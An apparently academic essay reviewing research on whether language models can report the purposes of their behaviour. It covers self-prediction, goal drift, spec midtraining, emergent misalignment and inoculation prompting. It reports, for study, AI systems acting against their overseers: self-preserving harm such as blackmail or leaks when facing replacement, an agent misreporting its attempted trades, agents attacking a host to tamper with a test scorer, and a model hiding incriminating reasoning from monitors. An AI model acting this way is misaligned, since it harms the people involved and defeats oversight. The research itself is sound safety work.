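The state that drives a model's behaviour may also shape its answer when it is asked what the behaviour is for. This would be the closest thing in a model to what Anscombe called knowledge without observation. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, note that many philosophers take introspection to give people immediate and privileged access to their own mental states. Comsa and Shanahan follow other philosophers who drop the requirement of immediacy and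 give less weight to privileged access. In one of their cases, a model estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports the objection that introspection requires privileged access, not just a causal link between a state and a report of it. If a second model could estimate the temperature equally well from the same text, the first would have no privileged access to it.

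Finally, the agent may confabulate, which means giving a plausible reason that had no part in what it did. It might give the same answer to "What are backups for?" and "Why did you make this one?" If it ran the tool only because fine-tuning made the command probable, that answer correctly explains what backups are for but is a confabulation about why the agent made one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that some apparent introspection in current models is undoubtedly confabulation, and that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. But his experiments show that models can sometimes give accurate self-reports.

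An experimenter can separate the four sources by changing what each depends on.

| Source of the answer | What it depends on | A change that should alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What the model has read about backups | A document that gives the tool a different use |
| Inference from output | The log | An edited log |
| Access to the driving state | The state that makes the agent run the tool | A change to that state while the log stays the same |
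| Confabulation | What would sound like a good reason | A question that hints at another reason |

A model could describe its behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the purpose. "I run the tool before every change" describes a behaviour, "I ran it because you asked for a merge" names the cue, and "I ran it so that we can undo the merge" states a purpose.

### A very small change that produces a self-description

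Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a behaviour it learned in training without having been shown a description of it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) credit Betley and colleagues with demonstrating it in January 2025. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, they ask how little training produces it. They fine-tuned three models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. One learned to choose risky gambles over safe ones, another to write insecure code, and the third to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a certain word without saying it first.

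The researchers left the original weights W alone and trained a small addition, called an adapter:

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here x is the input to part of a layer, h is its output, and α scales the adapter's effect. The rank r limits how complicated that effect can be. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is one number and the adapter can only add a multiple of B to the output. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, this means training 20,000 numbers instead of 64 million.

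They also tried a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activity. They adjusted one version directly to make the desired responses in the fine-tuning data more probable. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

| Trained behaviour | Rank-32 adapters in all layers | One rank-1 adapter in one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
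| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Removing the insecure-code direction from the risk vectors barely affected the answers about risk, and vectors from one domain produced self-aware answers in the other only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. So the models had apparently not acquired a general ability to inspect themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that they may instead be adopting "self-aware personas" suited to each context.

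The same small change, a vector, makes such a model choose risky gambles and say "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The answer and the behaviour therefore share a cause, which they would not if the model were only reciting general knowledge. But this does not settle how much access the model has to its own behaviour. The vector could produce both by pushing the model towards everything connected with risk, without the model using any information about its choices when it answers. A useful control would ask about someone else, such as a cautious banker. If the model called the banker a risk-taker too, the vector would only have made the word more probable.

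The questions about gambles and code concern behaviour. A model that correctly says its code is insecure has not said what the insecurity is for, and the fine-tuning may not have given the insecurity a purpose. Only the Make Me Say questions are about an aim, such as "What word do you want the user to say?", and the models answered these least well. These questions also presuppose that the model wants the user to say something. One version lists ten words, so a random guess would be right a tenth of the time.

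To find out whether "ring" is really the model's aim, one could use the test that Ward and colleagues tried with "banana" and see whether the model stops hinting once the user has said the word. If it stops, the stated aim matches the aim that controls its behaviour. If it keeps hinting, it may only have learned to allude to rings.

Other fine-tuning has made models worse at describing themselves. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, but its score for listing the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some access to them, since its verbal reports were more accurate than a probe of its activity. It mainly failed when it had to produce the whole list on request. A backup agent that can't explain its routine unprompted might likewise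 answer correctly when asked about a particular case.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

One way to rule out that a model is only inferring facts about itself from its output is to give a second model the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues did this in *Looking Inward* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama. If Llama relied only on these examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well.

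On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6 per cent of the time. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent, so the gap remained.

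The models also had some information about how likely their different responses were. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. Llama came much closer to this standard after training on itself, with an average error of 8.7 points instead of 23, although the training examples had included only its most likely response to each prompt.

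Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it had not simply memorised a description of itself.

The researchers think the models may have simulated themselves. To predict the second character of its response to an unfinished sentence about a mountain, a model could internally compute that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they had yet to write. Self-simulation also requires very little self-knowledge. A backup agent could correctly predict that it would stop at an empty file by running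 the same computation that makes it stop, without any information about why stopping is a good idea.

The advantage disappeared on a question closer to motives, when the models had to predict whether they would give up an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another negative result, in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The book concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed overall.

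### Explanations that keep up with changed behaviour

When a model is trained to explain itself, the explanations in its training data describe an earlier version of it. If its behaviour changes, it may go on explaining the old behaviour, but Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen.

Their main model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "Hint: A". From each pair of answers, the researchers wrote an explanation saying whether the answer would change without the hint, and what it would become. They then trained the model with

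loss = −log p(e|q) + λ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term is small if the model answers question q with explanation e. The second measures how far its answers to ordinary questions have moved from those of the original model, p₀, and λ sets how strongly training discourages such movement.

The model's behaviour drifted somewhat anyway. Where the old and new behaviour needed different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. It did so 82 per cent of the time when the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63 per cent when it decided whether to refuse requests from users with different stated roles. Training had never included an explanation of the new behaviour. Without the second term, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

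The model's explanations also matched behaviour that the researchers added deliberately. They trained the model to answer nonsense questions in particular ways while it learned to explain its answers to real ones. It then gave the correct explanation for 90.5 per cent of the nonsense questions, even though its training had included no explanations of those answers. A version that had not been trained on the nonsense answers did no better than chance at explaining them.

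The explanations used in training can even describe a different model. When Guo and colleagues replaced all of them with explanations of Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53 per cent of cases, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent, but it still explained itself better than it explained Llama. In another experiment, they kept regenerating the explanations and made a chosen share of them wrong. The effect persisted when 70 per cent were correct and collapsed at 60 per cent.

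Accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation uses the state behind the behaviour, so the researchers also intervened in the network. For example, they copied the activity at one layer and one word from a question where the hint mattered into a question where it did not. They then measured how much this changed the model's answer and how much it changed its explanation. Across layers and words, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some of this is probably because both tasks begin with reading the same question, since the correlation was still 0.527 in the model whose explanations had not kept up. The difference between the two figures is better evidence than the 0.89 alone that answering and explaining had come to share some processing.

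These explanations, such as "without the hint, I would have answered B", identify what influenced the model but not what it was trying to achieve. When given just a few examples in its prompt, the original model explained itself correctly in only 14 to 18 per cent of cases.

### Asking about outcomes instead of cues

The same kind of training could test statements of purpose if the questions were about outcomes. Engineers could ask the backup agent, "If a restorable copy already existed, would you still run the tool?" and "If the tool wrote an empty file, would you still make the change?" They could then check each prediction by putting the agent in that situation. An agent that correctly predicted what it would do in all four variations on the backup would have described its aim quite precisely, even if it never used the words "so that".

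Asking an agent to predict its own behaviour would also expose some confabulation. Suppose the agent says that it makes backups so that people can restore the data, but predicts that it would carry on if a backup file were empty. If that prediction is right, the stated purpose does not control that step. If the agent instead predicts that it would stop, but then carries on, it is wrong about its behaviour as well.

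Guo and colleagues point out that if removing a cue almost never changes what the model does, the correct explanation is nearly always "no change", and training teaches the model only to repeat that. This would be a serious problem for an agent that runs the backup tool in every situation, because it would need some sensitivity to the outcome before anyone could train it to report that sensitivity. Correct predictions could also come from self-simulation, so they would show that the agent can report its aim accurately, but not that it thinks of it as an aim.

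### Stated goals and pursued goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) compared the goals agents stated with those they pursued. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but first to maximise profits until the fund reached five billion dollars. Once it did, the agent had to notice the change, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. In some runs the agent also received emails and news articles that favoured profits.

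The researchers measured drift partly by what the agents bought. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission stocks in an undisturbed run and 60 per cent in the corresponding test run, its score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They scored failure to sell the old stocks separately. At the end, they told the agent, "Please state the goal that you are generally following", and used another language model to sort the answers.

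Stated goals mostly matched behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted, and never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted most, and with the added pressure it usually stated a goal that conflicted with its original one. But in the longer runs without added pressure, GPT-4o was less likely than Claude 3.5 Haiku to state a drifted goal, even though it drifted more by both measures.

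In an example transcript, the agent said it would maintain the low-emission strategy but tried to put half its budget into two high-emission companies with better returns. The orders failed because the stocks were unavailable. Its closing summary listed only the low-emission purchases and described them as "maintaining alignment" with the strategy. The summary was accurate about what the agent had bought (the contents of the basket, in Anscombe's terms) but misleading about what it had tried to buy (the shopping list).

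The overall agreement doesn't show that the models had access to whatever drove their trades. When they answered, their input still contained the original instructions and a full record of what they had done. A model could copy its goal from the instructions, or infer a different one from its purchases, as any reader could. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from prompts. If a model had acquired its goal in training, a tester could ask about it in a new conversation, where the model would have neither instructions nor a record to read.

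### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act. Like the backup agent's written plan, this reasoning can affect the next step, but it can also leave out something important. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases.

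Investigators still rely on such reasoning to judge what agents were trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded from the agents' reasoning that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so the agents could trick or tamper with it.

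A reader with only a log of commands might not have been able to tell this aim from stealing the answers, which some agents also wanted to do. A judgement of this kind is more credible when it rests on agreement between many agents' reasoning and their later actions than when it rests on a single agent's answer to "Why did you do that?"

Written reasoning may become less reliable evidence as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better at controlling its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

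### Knowing a purpose without speech

If a model can get a correct statement of purpose from a manual, giving that statement isn't sufficient for knowing what a step is for. It may not be necessary either. Lindsey argues that introspection, at least, does not depend on language. People who can neither speak nor write can presumably still introspect, and some researchers think certain animals can too. Comsa and Shanahan mention a programme by Kammerer and Frankish that defines introspection loosely so that it can be studied in animals and AI systems.

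An animal can have information about the purpose of an action without having any about its own mind. The rats in the devaluation tests used what they had learned about the lever and the food, but they did not need to represent themselves as wanting the food. Likewise, a small network that tracked whether data could be restored, and used this to choose its steps, would have some knowledge of what a backup is for.

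It would be harder to show that the network also had information about its own aim, but the self-prediction experiments do not, in principle, depend on language. Engineers could add a second output that reserves disk space before the network learns which change is coming and whether a good copy exists. If the network were then told both facts and reserved space only when it was going to make a backup, it would be predicting its behaviour without words.

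Researchers could test whether the network has an aim by letting it choose a program to take over while it is switched off. One program would write the usual file, which nobody could restore, and the other would write a restorable copy in an unfamiliar format. If the network had learned from other tasks what each program does and chose the second, it would be passing on the purpose of its task rather than its usual procedure.

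The best argument for requiring speech is that words can express distinctions that behaviour rarely reveals. An administrator can say that she protects the records for the customers and not for the auditors, although both aims lead her to do the same thing almost every day. A network without language could have one of these aims only if something in its inputs or training distinguished customers from auditors. To find out which aim it had, engineers would have to build a case in which the two required different actions. Lacking language therefore limits which purposes a small network is likely to know and makes them harder to discover. The network could still know that a copy is for restoring data, if it receives and uses information about restoration.

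## Training the same behaviour with different reasons

Language models get most of their information about restoration, and about purposes in general, from text. Engineers can therefore vary the purpose described in a model's training text while keeping the behaviour it learns the same. Suppose they train one copy of the backup agent on documents explaining that the company makes backups so that it can restore lost data, and another on documents explaining that auditors want a record of a backup before every change. They then fine-tune both copies on the same 5,000 demonstrations of the routine and test both in cases where the two reasons call for different actions, for example when the file is empty but the log records a successful backup.

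The two companies' agents were identical because the difference between their scoring programs never affected training. Here the documents change the parameters, so the copies can differ. Both copies were trained on the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't explain any difference between them. The engineers also need a copy trained on the documents but not the demonstrations, because the documents alone might produce the behaviour.

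### Two reasons for preferring cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A model spec is a developer's description of how its models should behave. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about a spec. They call the method midtraining because it comes after general training on text and before fine-tuning.

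For a simple demonstration, the researchers wrote two specs for a model with certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these tastes by a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other by a liking for things associated with American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

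Models that had read the documents but received only general instruction training, without the conversations about cheese, showed the values less strongly. The conversations therefore contributed to the effect, even though they fit either value equally well. In CoinRun, designers had to move the coin in some training levels to show which goal they meant, whereas here the documents resolved a similar ambiguity without new demonstrations.

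The result doesn't show how they did so. Documents about the first spec presumably mention low prices far more often than documents about the second. Fine-tuning on cheese may have strengthened whatever associations with cheese the model had learned from the documents, without the model treating affordability as a reason for anything.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on more serious behaviour. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning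 examples were short conversations without tools, so they looked very different from the tests.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a very large difference on the first model. On the second, fine-tuning with written reasoning had already removed most of the harmful actions, and adding the documents brought a much smaller improvement.

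That further gain also shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 1,250 to 80,000. With the most data, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions whether or not it had been trained on the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for similar results, so the documents mainly saved data. These comparisons used one training run each, and a test on which both methods score near zero can't show which is better. The written reasoning in the examples also gives reasons, so the convergence doesn't count against the value of reasons. It suggests that a model can learn them from many worked cases about as well as from documents that state them.

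Li and colleagues made another comparison that gives more direct evidence of what the explanations contribute. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and the third added many detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful actions. If explanations worked only by helping a model derive the right action in new cases, subrules without explanations should not have helped as they did. Some of the benefit may come from having more text of any kind about the rules.

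Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action, and explanations reduced this more than subrules did. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20 per cent to 2 with explanations and to 12 with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent to 0 with explanations and to 2 with subrules. Schauer's worry that people who look behind a rule stop treating it as a rule might lead one to expect the opposite. But the explanations covered why the model should follow the rules as well as why the rules exist, so they may have discouraged loose interpretation directly.

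### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic used related methods on its commercial models. Anthropic measured the results itself, mostly on tests it had designed. In three of these tests, a model can serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option 22 per cent of the time on average.

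The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but its responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

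The action was correct in both sets, so the large difference must come from something else in the responses. The number of transcripts doesn't explain it, because the researchers found similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set. The ethical reasoning is a plausible cause, but the extra instructions could also have changed the tone, the length or how openly the assistant dealt with the people involved. A good control would be another model trained on refusals with equally long explanations unrelated to why the action is wrong.

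In the most efficient dataset, users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant answers thoughtfully. The assistant never faces a temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of the reasoned refusals. If the model had learned only to refuse in certain scenes, conversations in which someone else has to act should not have helped, so this is some of the best evidence that a principle carried over from advice to action.

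In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour after training on advice was 19 per cent, hardly better than at the start. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but nobody tested this separately from its other effects.

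Some methods improved behaviour without giving the model reasons. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task and made the system prompts more varied. Training on these conversations improved behaviour in the tests faster than training on the plain ones. This is probably because Claude had learned its good behaviour mostly in chats without tools and did not carry it over to a setting with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the test scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

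Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. The stories include the characters' reasons for acting as they do. Kutasov and colleagues admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

After training on documents about Claude, the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently. The difference remained when fine-tuning included good answers about values, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what a character called Claude values, and why, without fully applying this to itself.

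Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. Most experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, the tests cover only certain scenarios, and they can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations. They do not claim that the methods would stop a model from exploiting badly designed rewards. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on these tests, but the researchers say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would do serious harm.

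### Insecure code for a class

In the experiments so far, the reasons were meant to improve a model's behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that a missing reason can make it worse. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect the paper calls emergent misalignment. For example, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a killer to a user who was fed up with her husband. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

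In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security holes, for example to teach a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent a model perceives behind the assistant's responses matters, as well as their content. In Anscombe's terms, writing the same code falls under different descriptions, since the assistant is sabotaging a user's program in one dataset and helping a teacher in the other.

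Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the main experiment with 240 prompts instead of the original eight questions. They point out that the original team chose those eight to show interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 20 per cent on those questions but 6 per cent on 48 fixed in advance. The effect recurred in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

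Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models at intervals during training and found that they usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the last saved version before it had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the task. A model can therefore write much the same insecure code with or without broad misalignment, depending on how long training continues. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice instead of code became misaligned, and much earlier, probably because the training material was already close to the questions about harm.

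Larger models may be affected more because they are better at recognising that unannounced security holes are a kind of deception, or because they have broader internal features that connect bad code with other bad behaviour. The replication doesn't show which explanation is right. It compared insecure code with secure code, so it did not retest the educational control.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Conditional misalignment*. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after all when the test questions included cues from the educational training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. This complicates the original interpretation, because the stated reason had confined the wider change to contexts that resembled the training rather than preventing it.

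A topic can confine bad behaviour in the same way without giving any reason for it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20 per cent containing fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip.

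### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can use this effect deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it hardly ever became misaligned on other subjects. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

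Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same method and found that it reduced cheating on programming tests, flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent when Anthropic used it in reinforcement learning.

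Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the examples are to the model. A small calculation shows how this could work. Let g be a model's general tendency to misbehave and c the contribution of the added instruction, with the probability of misbehaviour

p = 1/(1 + e^−(g + c))

Training on one example of misbehaviour raises g, the model's general tendency to misbehave, by α(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gave that example. Suppose g is −2.2 and α is 0.5. Without the instruction, c is 0 and p is about 0.1, so the example raises g by 0.45, and the model's ordinary rate of misbehaviour rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. If the instruction makes c 4.4, p is about 0.9, so g rises by only 0.05 and the ordinary rate stays close to 10 per cent. A real network has no separate number for its general tendency, but the size of an update still depends in this way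 on how probable the example already was.

In this calculation, the instruction works by making the behaviour more probable, whether or not it gives a good reason to behave that way. Wichers and colleagues found that the more an instruction made the original model misbehave, the better it usually protected the model, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. But on one model, their instructions reduced cheating after training even though none of them had produced any cheating before it.

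Kutasov and colleagues tried what looks like the reverse of inoculation. They put an instruction beginning "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before examples of very good behaviour, and found that this reduced misbehaviour more than the same examples did without the instruction. Good behaviour is improbable after such an instruction, so each example produces a larger update. The instruction gives no reason to behave well and, if anything, gives a reason to behave badly.

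Later work has found limits to the method. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could bring back misaligned answers in a model inoculated against them. Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, can trigger such answers if they resemble the inoculation prompt in form. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the context for misbehaviour, and the model's behaviour depended more on the token's presence than on its meaning. Negating the instruction often still produced misaligned answers, although this varied widely between training runs.

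Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what the triggers have in common. Their inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt. The researchers compared the network's internal activity on each of many other prompts with its average activity on the training examples. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often a prompt brought back misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which biases the 0.89 upward, and they did not test whether changing the activity changes the behaviour.

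Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, traced part of the problem to using the same instruction, which requests the unwanted behaviour, on every example. The model is never trained on the wanted behaviour without that request, so it may express the wanted behaviour less, and the unwanted behaviour can appear in other contexts. They left the instruction off a small set of examples that showed only the wanted behaviour, gave these examples varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted behaviour declined in all six experiments, including under kinds of prompt they had not used in training.

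### Grasping a reason or strengthening associations

All these results could mean either that a model grasps the reason for a behaviour and acts from it, or that the text changes which associations training strengthens. In a trivial sense the second is always true, since training can only change a network's parameters, but the two explanations predict different behaviour. A model that has grasped a reason treats the behaviour as a way of serving it, and will change what it does on learning that the behaviour no longer serves that reason, whereas a model with only the association produces more of whatever its training linked with the behaviour, even when the reason doesn't apply.

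Meaning clearly matters to some extent. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction mentioning subtle errors in the code with a very similar one that didn't mention them, and only the first protected the model. They also trained a model to speak Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob". Afterwards, "You are Bob" was about as effective an inoculation prompt as "You always speak in Spanish", although it mentions no language. The corresponding prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice", was less effective. These results rule out an explanation based only on the prompts' wording, but not one based on associations, since the model learned to associate Bob with Spanish.

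For inoculation, the second explanation fits the evidence better. If GPT-4.1 had understood that it was writing insecure code to help a teacher, a later mention of education should not have made its answers to unrelated questions more harmful, and a prompt with the opposite meaning should not have worked as a trigger. Riché and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest evidence. They replaced the instruction with an adapter, which states no reason for the behaviour. They had already trained the adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they kept it fixed during the main training and then removed it. Across nine experiments, this suppressed unwanted behaviour roughly as well as inoculation prompting or better, though the uncertainty was large, and it left fewer surprising triggers.

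The experiments with specs and with Claude are harder to judge. A grasp of principles would explain why training on advice about users' dilemmas led to restraint in the model's own, but so would a strengthened general character that the model associates with thoughtful ethical talk. Betley and colleagues describe research that found something similar for bad behaviour. Training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. A persona can make a model behave well in many situations without the model ever working out what a particular rule is for.

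### An experiment that would separate them

Li and colleagues tested their cheese models on new items and opinions. A sharper test would change the prices of the original cheeses. If Brie suddenly cost much less than cream cheese, a model that preferred cream cheese because it was affordable should switch to Brie, even though fine-tuning directly strengthened its preference for cream cheese. The model trained on the pro-American documents should keep choosing cream cheese. If both models switched equally often, the price change alone would probably be responsible. If neither switched, the preference for cream cheese would not depend on the reason in the documents.

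This test has a weakness, because the first model might have two separate habits, choosing cream cheese and choosing cheap things, and the second might override the first. Backups allow a stricter test, since the agent has to work out from several facts whether a file can restore data.

Suppose both sets of documents use the same words and differ only in which effect is the purpose. In one set, the company runs the tool to be able to restore data, and the auditors' record is a by-product. In the other, the company runs the tool to give the auditors their record, and the ability to restore data is a by-product. The demonstrations are identical and contain only ordinary backups. Neither set describes the test cases, because the agent could then follow those descriptions as subrules.

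| Situation | Agent that acts on the restoration purpose | Agent that acts on the record-keeping purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The log records a successful backup, but the file is empty | Holds the change | Makes the change |
| A current, restorable copy exists, but the log has no entry | Makes the change | Runs the tool first |

Each purpose calls for caution in only one of the two situations, so a general increase in caution could not produce the whole pattern. Suppose the agent with the restoration documents holds the change in 90 per cent of runs with an empty file, and the agent with the record-keeping documents in 20 per cent. If the difference reverses in the second situation, the agents are using the relation between the backup and its purpose, since their documents contained the same words. If both hold the change in about 60 per cent of runs with an empty file, they have learned from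 the documents to associate backups with restoring data and with auditors, but not which of the two the backup is for.

Engineers could then check the result by changing the network activity that encodes the purpose, as in the Sokoban experiments, and seeing whether each agent starts making the other's choices. They would also need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, since a small model might fail only because it can't combine so many facts. In experiments on emergent misalignment from insecure code, the same training affected large and small models very differently.
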